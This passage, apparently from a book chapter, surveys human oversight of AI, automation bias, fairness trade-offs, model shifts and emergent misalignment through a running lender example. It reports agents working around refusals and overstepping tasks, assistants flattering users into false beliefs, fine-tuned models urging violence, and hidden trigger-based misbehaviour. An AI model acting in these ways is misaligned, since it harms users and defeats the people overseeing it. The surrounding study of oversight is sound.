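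People also become less careful when the prompts stay on. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence of what someone wants, and a tool that uses this record to learn when to stop asking may be learning from their tiredness. The same study points out that an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the task required. After a refusal, agents look for another way to reach the goal, so blocking one action does not necessarily prevent the result.

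Some evidence suggests that experienced users supervise differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the work instead of answering approval prompts. Watching helps only if they notice a problem before the agent does something they can't reverse.

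*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes that agents confirm the goal before they start, ask for approval only when an action is risky, and make mistakes recoverable. The applicant's agent could compare offers freely, ask before sending a payslip, and be barred from signing a contract. Fixed limits like the last one work even when nobody is paying attention. If the agent's software can only save drafts, a careless click cannot submit an application, and an inspector can confirm this before anyone uses it. Repeated "Continue?" prompts give much weaker protection, even though they appear to give the user more control.

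### What meaningful human control requires

In the debate on autonomous weapons, diplomats and campaigners began to demand "meaningful human control" because having a person somewhere in the process seemed too little. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light goes on takes part in the attack without controlling it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned the phrase into two conditions that they think should apply to other systems too:

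- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Likewise, a system tracks the relevant facts or reasons only if it would behave differently when they were different. An image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background did not meet this condition. It gave the right answers for the photographs it was given, but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

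The lender counts missed payments because they suggest that a person may not repay. When the credit file contains a namesake's missed payment, the applicant scores 6 whether or not they have ever missed one, so the formula does not track the lender's reason in this case. The system as a whole could still track it if a loan officer checks the identity behind each missed payment and can correct the score.

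Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so no single person both understands it and feels responsible for its use. The lender would be in the same position if its supplier's engineers knew that the model was unreliable for freelancers, but the manager who signed the refusals did not.

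A designer can do much to secure tracking. Once the lender has listed the facts that should matter, a tester can change them one at a time and see whether the decision changes as it should. The designer can also keep the system away from cases it handles badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot safely deal with cyclists, and the lender could similarly send all freelancers to an officer. But somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant, and whose. A program that served a lender's wish to profit from late fees would also satisfy the tracking condition. The two philosophers accept this because they regard meaningful human control as necessary for a good system but not sufficient.

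A designer can do less about tracing. They can write a clear manual, plan the training and assign a named officer to every decision. These steps don't ensure that the officer understands the model and feels responsible for the outcome, so somebody has to test for both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this calls for psychological research into what people are able and motivated to do.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act combines requirements of both kinds. Like the Act's other main rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring, it will apply from December 2027. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

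- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

An inspector can check the last two by trying them, but the first three describe what goes on in the overseer's mind. The provider can supply instructions and warnings, though these won't show whether the overseer has understood anything.

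### How well people use the power to override

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made by software alone, fourteen stressed that officials must be free to use their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared the policies with research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them.

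Overseers fail both by trusting a system too much and by overriding it when they shouldn't. London police officers who checked the matches of a facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores that favoured releasing a defendant, and treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. But Green also cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

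A reviewer can override a program often and still make its decisions worse, although some official guidance treats frequent disagreement as the sign of a real review. Suppose the lender's program gets 10 of 100 decisions wrong, and two officers each override it 10 times. The first corrects 8 mistakes and reverses 2 correct decisions, which leaves 4 errors. The second corrects 2 mistakes and reverses 8 correct decisions, which leaves 16. Both have an override rate of 10%, but the second officer leaves more errors than the program made on its own.

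Green also complains that a promise of human oversight makes people accept algorithms they should reject, and then puts the blame on staff. After a false facial recognition match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green therefore wants public agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and get public approval before they start. It seems reasonable to demand at least the evidence from lenders too.

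Experiments with doctors show how strongly wrong advice can influence them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
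|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers invented the advice and made it wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so these percentages are unlikely to hold in practice. The table also doesn't show how participants did without advice. A simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did make that comparison. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were alone.

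Training does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician reports on a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. Physicians whose GPT-4o advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose advice was error-free.

The influence may be smaller in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial with real patients, in which the researchers tested whether a classifier could tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. The classifier did hardly better than chance, which is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. The trial does not show how they would have responded to a wrong assessment.

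*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Many organisations require written reasons for every override and none for agreement, which makes agreeing easier. The lender could avoid this by asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions instead.

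### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also add measures that make people think before they accept a suggestion, which researchers call cognitive forcing. The lender's software could hide the score until the loan officer has read the file and recorded a decision. An inspector can easily confirm that the score stays hidden until then. In the New York flat-price experiments described earlier, writing down an estimate first removed the disadvantage of seeing the model's weights.

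*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that forcing reduces over-reliance more reliably than explanations do, at least in tasks with a single decision. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations helped only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem. But three versions of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased advice on 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. The failure was clearest among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need the help most.

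The details of the design matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI system produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered how the result would change if a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort. Adding the second exercise brought no clear benefit. Yet participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a company that chose by asking its users would have picked the less effective design. Ghosh and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people often found the most effective measures frustrating.

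Even an attentive overseer may not improve on the program. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial in which physicians used AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Both groups diagnosed better than physicians with conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone. A lender whose officers do not improve on its program might still want them to make the decisions so that somebody is accountable for them. It should then give applicants that reason, and not promise that the officers will make the decisions more accurate.

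Officers' working conditions can make a good interface ineffective. An officer whose bonus depends on how many files they close has a reason to accept every score. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody oversee a system if they benefit from approving its output, and that overseers regularly do the task without AI to keep their skills. An inspector can read such rules in advance, but only tests with planted errors, like those described earlier, would show whether officers still catch mistakes.

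### When the influence lies in what an assistant says

A conversational assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude usually does not make decisions for its user. If our applicant asks one whether to borrow the money, they can ignore the answer, argue with it or close the window, so they have full control over the decision. The assistant can still influence them by flattering them, leaving out a risk or steering them towards something they do not care about.

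In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested how far 25 language models support people's own judgement. They defined human agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by acting in one's environment, and chose six kinds of behaviour they thought would support it. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote test messages from imaginary users and screened them down to 500. Another model, o3, scored each answer out of ten, deducting points for listed faults. The table gives scores averaged over all 25 models.

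| Behaviour | What a high-scoring answer does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for a crucial missing fact | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts the user's unusual priority instead of steering them towards, say, money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement the user did not ask about | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
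| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to act as, for example, a romantic partner | 33.0% |

No developer did well at everything. Anthropic's models had the best overall result but the worst on value manipulation, at 25.1%. Scores also changed sharply between versions, with Claude 3.5 models scoring around 90% on social boundaries and Claude 4 models between 12% and 24%. Developers could evidently produce this behaviour, so its absence in later models was not technically necessary. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so anyone assessing a current assistant would have to run the tests again.

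To check the automatic judge, o3, the researchers had 468 people rate 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while individual raters' agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The judge was therefore closer to the average view than a typical rater was, but people differ a good deal over what supports agency. Each test is also just a single message in English, written by a model. The tests measure what an assistant says, not whether anyone's judgement suffers.

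In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the study mainly measured the potential for these effects. One Claude model filtered out mostly irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

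Among severe cases, potential for distorted beliefs was the most common type, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those on software. The risk to beliefs came mostly from flattery. The assistant emphatically confirmed users' suspicions, such as that someone was persecuting them, and rarely made things up.

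Users showed signs of having adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations with Claude, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures probably miss many cases, because people who regret something later may never tell Claude.

The study used Anthropic's models to rate Anthropic's own product, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating its rates as precise. When they checked the model's ratings against human ones, over 95% were within one level. A "moderate" rating therefore counts as agreeing with a "severe" one, so the number of severe cases could be quite inaccurate. The differences between topics are more convincing than any single rate because they are so large.

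The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs, but those in which users had acted against their values got a smaller share. People apparently notice when a message does not sound like them, but not when they have adopted a false belief. A developer that relied on satisfaction ratings would therefore miss the false beliefs and might train its assistant to encourage them. In the same data, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed.

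### Keeping a control and keeping one's judgement

People can have control over a system, in the sense of being able to change what it does, without keeping their own judgement, which means still weighing the matter by reasons they accept. The radiologists were free to reject every suggestion, and Claude's users could stop reading at any time, yet many of them went along with bad advice. Conversely, an applicant who cannot change a refusal may understand perfectly well what is wrong with it. A designer can build a control and test it before launch, but somebody has to watch people use the system to see whether they still judge for themselves, because that depends on their workload, their trust in the system and the information it gives them.

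Some people prefer to delegate decisions and may have good reasons, which is an argument against designing systems to make everyone stop and think. An applicant who lets the program decide because it answers the same day might resent a page of reflective questions, and a designer who insists on them is putting their own idea of a good decision ahead of the applicant's. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself, and that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that experienced users may prefer one useful answer to a clarifying question. Their test of important decisions is open to the same objection, because the assistant loses points for giving a decision to an imaginary user who asks outright for one and explains why.

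Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on a theory of responsibility in which someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen that method and is responsible for the result. Delegating to a program can likewise be a person's own choice, provided they know roughly what they are handing over. Users whom an assistant has gradually convinced of a conspiracy do not meet that condition, because they have not noticed any change.

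The objection is also much weaker when a mistake would harm somebody else. A loan officer who accepts every score is delegating a decision about the applicant, who never agreed to the delegation. The lender can fairly require officers to record their own view before they see the score, even if they find it tedious. It should demand less of applicants, explaining plainly how the program and the officer would each decide and letting them choose. It should ask again when the terms change, because someone who agreed to a formula with three features has not agreed to a network that reads every transaction in their account.

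## Why fairness and harm depend on conditions of use

A lender could follow all the advice so far and still treat some customers unfairly. It could use a short formula with sensible categories, explain every refusal, answer appeals on time and have officers form their own view before they see the score. The formula might still reject far more of the reliable borrowers in one town than in the next. That depends on who applies in each town, which an inspector cannot learn from the formula. Harm also depends on the borrower, because the same loan can help one household and ruin another.

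### Equal accuracy and unequal mistakes

Suppose the lender uses a model that flags applicants it expects to default, and refuses everyone it flags. Two groups of 100 people apply.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 20 | 40 |
| Would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Defaulters the model flags | 15 (75%) | 30 (75%) |
| Reliable borrowers the model flags | 10 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15 of 25 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
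| Share of reliable borrowers wrongly flagged | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 20 of 60 (33.3%) |

The model identifies the same share of defaulters in both groups, and a borrower it flags is equally likely to default in either group. Yet a reliable borrower in Group B is almost three times as likely to be refused as one in Group A. Nobody wrote a rule about the groups, and the model may not include group membership as a feature.

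Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this result:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of reliable borrowers the model flags. PPV is the share of flags that are correct, FNR is the share of defaulters the model misses, and p is the base rate, the share of the group who would default. In the example, PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, so only p / (1 − p) differs. It is 0.25 for Group A and 0.67 for Group B, so their false positive rates are 12.5% and 33.3%.

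The lender can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up one of the other equalities. Suppose it lowers the rate in Group B to 12.5%. If the model still catches 75% of defaulters there, 80% of its flags will be right, so a flag will be more reliable in Group B than in Group A. If 60% of its flags are still right, the model will catch only 28% of the defaulters in Group B.

A public dispute over COMPAS, the American risk score, concerned this conflict. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants who did not. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both statements were correct. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants,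 so an equally reliable label had to have unequal error rates of some kind. The equation does not determine which measure a court should care about, or whether the recorded rates reflect behaviour or policing.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions. The scores should be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% really do default. Defaulters should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who repay. If x is the average score of defaulters and y that of people who repay, calibration requires:

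Group A: 0.2 = 0.2x + 0.8y

Group B: 0.4 = 0.4x + 0.6y

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so the model gives every defaulter a score of 100% and everyone else 0%. The three conditions can therefore all hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal, which makes the two equations identical. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that if the conditions hold approximately, the predictions must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal. The proof does not depend on how anyone calculates the scores, so it also applies to a loan officer's estimates.

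### Tolerances, checklists and cleaned data

Lenders rarely need exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed each of Chouldechova's three measures to differ by up to 5 percentage points between groups. They found many possible combinations of error rates that met all three limits when the groups' base rates were less than 20 points apart. Base rates commonly differ by 10 to 15 points.

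All three measures can be within 5 points of each other across Groups A and B, even though the groups' default rates are 20 points apart. Suppose a more cautious and more precise model flags 14 people in Group A, 12 of them defaulters, and 27 in Group B, 24 of them defaulters. It catches 60% of defaulters in both groups. Its flags are right 86% of the time in Group A and 89% in Group B, and it wrongly flags 2.5% of reliable borrowers in Group A and 5% in Group B. But a reliable borrower in Group B is still twice as likely to be wrongly refused, so 5 points is a generous tolerance when the rates themselves are small.

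Bell and colleagues also tested the idea on five real datasets, including Taiwanese loan records. They searched for selections of people that met all the tolerances, using outcomes they already knew. This shows that suitable selections exist, but not that a training program would find them. Still, their work gives a lender good reason to measure the conflict before assuming it has to choose.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair. As long as two groups' data differ in some way, a model that passes every test on the list will fail some other test, even if the groups' base rates are equal. The paper defines a criterion very broadly, though, and many of the tests a model fails might not matter to anyone, so the theorem is best read as a warning against claiming to have certified a model as fair. The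 paper also proves that when base rates differ, features cannot help to predict the outcome if they contain no information about group membership, either overall or among people with the same outcome.

The lender might instead adjust its training data until both groups have the same base rate. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring study in which Sariola and colleagues did this by resampling, which changed the records but not the job market. The usual measures then suggested parity, but the researchers still found an absolute disparity of about 10% when they used data from an audit study, an experiment that typically compares how employers treat matched applicants.

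### When the applicants change

The lender's results also hold only for the people it has measured. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, distinguishes three types of distribution shift, each of which could affect the lender:

- **Covariate shift:** the mix of features changes. An advertising campaign might bring in many applicants who have just started their first job.
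- **Label shift:** the share of people with each outcome changes. More borrowers default in a recession.
- **Concept shift:** the same features come to mean something different for the outcome. If phone companies start reporting disputed bills, a missed payment becomes weaker evidence that someone cannot repay.

Suppose a large employer opens in Group B's town and the share of borrowers who would default falls from 40% to 20%. The model still catches 75% of defaulters and wrongly flags a third of reliable borrowers. Out of every 100 borrowers, it now flags 15 defaulters and about 27 reliable borrowers, so only 36% of its flags are right, down from 60%. The model has not changed, but the lender can no longer truthfully claim that a flag is equally likely to be right in both groups.

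The lender may take years to notice, because a borrower with a three-year loan may default in the third year. It also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Mougan Navarro points out that without outcomes it is extremely hard, and often impossible, to calculate accuracy or the fairness measures that depend on errors. He proposes comparing explanations of the model's scores instead. A program calculates how much each feature contributes to the scores of new applicants, for example with Shapley values, and checks whether the pattern differs from the one in the training data.

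This would probably reveal the applicants in their first jobs, because years in the job would contribute differently to their scores. But if the applicants' recorded figures stayed the same, it could not reveal that missed payments had become weaker evidence. The model would produce the same scores and explanations as before, and only the repayments would differ.

### Models that pass the same test

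Even if the applicants stay the same, the lender's next model may treat them differently. Training a neural network usually involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the records. A number called the seed determines these choices. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return any of many models from the same Rashomon set. This is a problem when models that do equally well on the test behave differently on cases unlike those in it.

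Underspecification is a separate problem from distribution shift, because models produced by the same procedure can respond differently to the same shift. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

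The researchers found similar differences in medical models. Ten models that detected diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data. Among ten models that classified skin conditions, some appeared to perform less equally across skin types than others. For one skin type, the models varied more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), though the researchers called this analysis exploratory.

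Newer work on speech recognition shows how much this can affect fairness. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech model with six seeds. The error rate, or share of words the model got wrong, differed between seeds by only 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in training, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection. The seed with the lowest error rate on the familiar kind of recording had the highest on Common Voice. On another test set, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points between seeds.

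Ginjala and colleagues also compared the seed with a deliberate design choice, how strongly the model compressed the audio. In a balanced comparison of nine runs, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression accounted for 8.3%. For gender and age, compression mattered far more than the seed. The seed had more influence than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons when the models were trained on 460 hours of speech, but in only 6 when they were trained on 960 hours of more varied speech. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models with different seeds become more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never do. More data and larger models may therefore reduce the problem, but a lender would have to train several models to find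 out whether this applies to its own.

An auditor's approval of a training procedure does not cover the models it later produces. This matters little for the three-feature formula, because anyone can compare the new weights with the old ones. But if a new neural network that reads bank transactions is as accurate as the old one on the same test, that is only weak evidence that it treats people the same way.

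### Predictions that change what they predict

People's reactions to a prediction can change the predicted outcome, which researchers call performative prediction. Suppose the lender charges the people it flags a higher interest rate instead of refusing them. The higher payments push some of them into default, and the lender's records then seem to confirm the model's prediction. Van de Poel's recommender system, which steers people into ever narrower material, may involve a similar loop.

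*Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) describes simulations in which apparently fair programs for directing police patrols led to runaway inequality. To see how this can happen, suppose two districts have the same crime rate, but past records show 11 offences in one and 10 in the other. Every day a program sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and offences are recorded only if the patrol sees them. The patrol will go to the first district every day, so that district's share of recorded offences will grow even though its crime rate is no higher.

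An inspector would find nothing wrong in the program's rule, as with the job advertisement that reached fewer women, because the feedback loop depends partly on the police and their records. Someone who also modelled how the patrols produce those records could have predicted the result, as the simulations showed.

Staff also react to models. Osoba and colleagues cite child welfare caseworkers who overrode a more accurate risk tool more often than was justified. They argue that even flawless components do not guarantee a flawless system.

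Reactions can also remove the conflict between fairness measures, because base rates partly depend on how people behave. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) presents a two-step solution. The institution first adds some randomness to its decisions to equalise the two groups' error rates. It then changes the stakes, such as the size of a fine or a benefit, until both groups behave alike and their base rates are equal too. For example, the lender might offer Group B a larger discount for paying on time until only 20% of its members default.

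Two borrowers who receive the same decision might then pay different prices because they belong to different groups. Penn and Patty show that different prices are not always necessary, but that an institution cannot in general guarantee equal stakes along with the other criteria. Their mathematical model assumes that people respond to incentives in a regular way. A lender could not tell from it how large the discount would have to be, or whether people who had lost their jobs could respond to the discount at all.

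### Conduct that nobody specified

The lender at least knew what its model was supposed to predict, but a language model can pick up behaviour that nobody asked for, in areas its developers were not working on. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a fine-tuning dataset of 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. After fine-tuning on this data, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money and argued for wiping out humanity.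 According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the data presented the flawed code as educational. The effect therefore depended on the context of the flawed code as well as on the code itself.

Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, reproduced the effect and also produced it by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. The effect also appeared when a grader rewarded wrong answers during training. Inside the model, the team found a pattern of activity associated with toxic characters in text. Strengthening this pattern made a normal GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. This is good evidence that the narrow training had strengthened something the model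 had already learned. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that explanations of this kind depend on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internal representations.

The size of the effect varies enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data and calculated:

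Shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60% would give a shift of 0.5. These are the averages for four of the models:

| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

Model size did not explain the ranking. Ministral also became less capable, so some of its bad answers may have been plain mistakes. Qwen's result may be due to its unusual architecture, only part of which the fine-tuning method could change. Each combination was trained with a single seed, which is a weakness because results can vary with the seed.

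Domingues and colleagues also asked the same fine-tuned models the eight questions from the original research. The models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on them, although their shift in discrimination was 0.18. A developer who used only these questions could easily have concluded that fine-tuning had not changed the models. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same score on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour.

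Other results suggest that the effect is easy to disturb. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports training six models on narrow bad advice and finding significant misalignment in only one, at 18% (plus or minus 8 points). The paper attributes the low rates to ordinary conversations mixed into the training data. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the effect of insecure code with 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery, but attributes it largely to differences in answer length. When the lengths were evened out, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which some remedies only hid the problem, so that models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when triggered by a particular context.

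Most of these experiments used deliberately bad data, and when Wang and colleagues used data written by people, they found the broad effect only under limited conditions. A lender that fine-tunes an assistant on its own letters is unlikely to end up with one that recommends bank robbery. But someone who had read all 6,000 programming examples would have predicted only that the model would write insecure code. The usual measure of training progress, error on the training data, would not have revealed the problem either, since *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) finds that in most cases misalignment increased as that error fell.

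### Guarantees that hold for every case

The mechanisms above might suggest that a designer can guarantee nothing about fairness or harm. That would be wrong, and privacy is the clearest counterexample. Leaking somebody's debts is a harm, and differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits it by mathematical proof. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

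for every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for every set S of possible outputs. In words, adding or removing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, a result that had a 10% chance without the applicant's data has at most about an 11% chance with it. Somebody who sees the result can therefore learn very little about whether the applicant was in the data, or what their record contained.

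An old survey method shows how a design can guarantee this. The lender wants to know how many customers have hidden debts. Each customer tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A customer with hidden debts says "yes" with probability 3/4 and one without them with probability 1/4. The answer can therefore change the odds that a customer has hidden debts by a factor of at most 3, which makes ε the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The lender can still estimate the total. If 35% of a large group say "yes", about 20% have hidden debts, because 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.35.

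The proof depends only on the coin's probabilities, so it holds whether customers are rich or poor, whether the economy is growing or in recession, and whatever else a snooper already knows. Establishing the bound doesn't require observing the survey in use, although someone should check that customers toss the coin.

Hard limits on actions, such as allowing an applicant's agent only to save drafts, also hold in every case. Lender's software that rejects any loan above 5,000 euros will do so even if the model has become generally malicious, provided that the model cannot alter the software.

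Formal verification extends this approach to more complicated properties by proving that a program meets a precise specification for every permitted input. In the lender's original formula, each missed payment subtracts 2 points, which proves that another missed payment can never raise anyone's score. For a neural network, a verification program can take a range of inputs and calculate limits on what each layer could produce. If even the worst final output within those limits is acceptable, the property holds for every input in the range. The calculated limits are often too wide, so the program may fail to prove a property that is true.

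Some fairness measures can hold by design. If the lender approves the 60 best-scoring applicants of every 100 in each group, the approval rates will be equal whoever applies. This measure is therefore an exception to the claim that fairness depends on the population.

### What the guarantees leave out

All these guarantees cover every case within their assumptions, not just a sample, so a change in the population or in people's behaviour cannot break them. This is possible because each guarantee concerns something the designer controls, such as the noise in an answer, the size of a loan or the number of approvals, but the proofs do not cover the consequences for people.

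Equal approval rates illustrate this. Suppose the lender ranks everyone perfectly and approves the best 60 in each group. In Group B, these are exactly the 60 people who would repay. In Group A, 80 people would repay, so the lender turns away 20 of them. The approval rates are equal, as guaranteed, but the lender refuses 25% of the reliable borrowers in Group A and none in Group B.

Differential privacy has similar gaps. It limits what a result reveals through one person's data, but not what people can infer from the general pattern. If the lender's survey shows that freelancers often have hidden debts, a freelancer who never took part may pay more for a loan. The bounds also add up when the lender publishes several results about the same people, so ten releases at ε = 0.1 can together reveal as much about them as one at ε = 1. The noise may also be unfair, since an error of 10 hardly matters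 in a count of 2,000 office workers but is larger than a count of eight seasonal workers.

Somebody also has to state the property before anyone can prove it. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, accept that design can provide strong mathematical guarantees of some qualities, such as privacy and safety. But they argue that nobody can specify all the goals, side effects and constraints of an autonomous system, so they recommend monitoring it after deployment. Their argument is more convincing for a language model that advises customers than for a program that adds three numbers. "Never lend more than 5,000 euros" is easy to specify, but "never give advice that leaves the customer worse off" depends on facts about the customer's life that the software may not have.

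A tight limit can also prevent the good the system is meant to do. The lender could rule out all harm from its loans by refusing everyone, but some of those people would then borrow from a worse lender. Even with a cap of 5,000 euros, it still has to find out how many people who borrow 3,000 fall behind on their rent to repay it. That number depends on their wages, their other debts and what happens to them after they sign.

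## Observing behaviour, and the limits of what it shows

The lender can learn how many borrowers skip the rent to repay a loan only by following them after they sign. It can collect such evidence in several ways, some before it launches a system and some afterwards, and each method misses things that another would detect.

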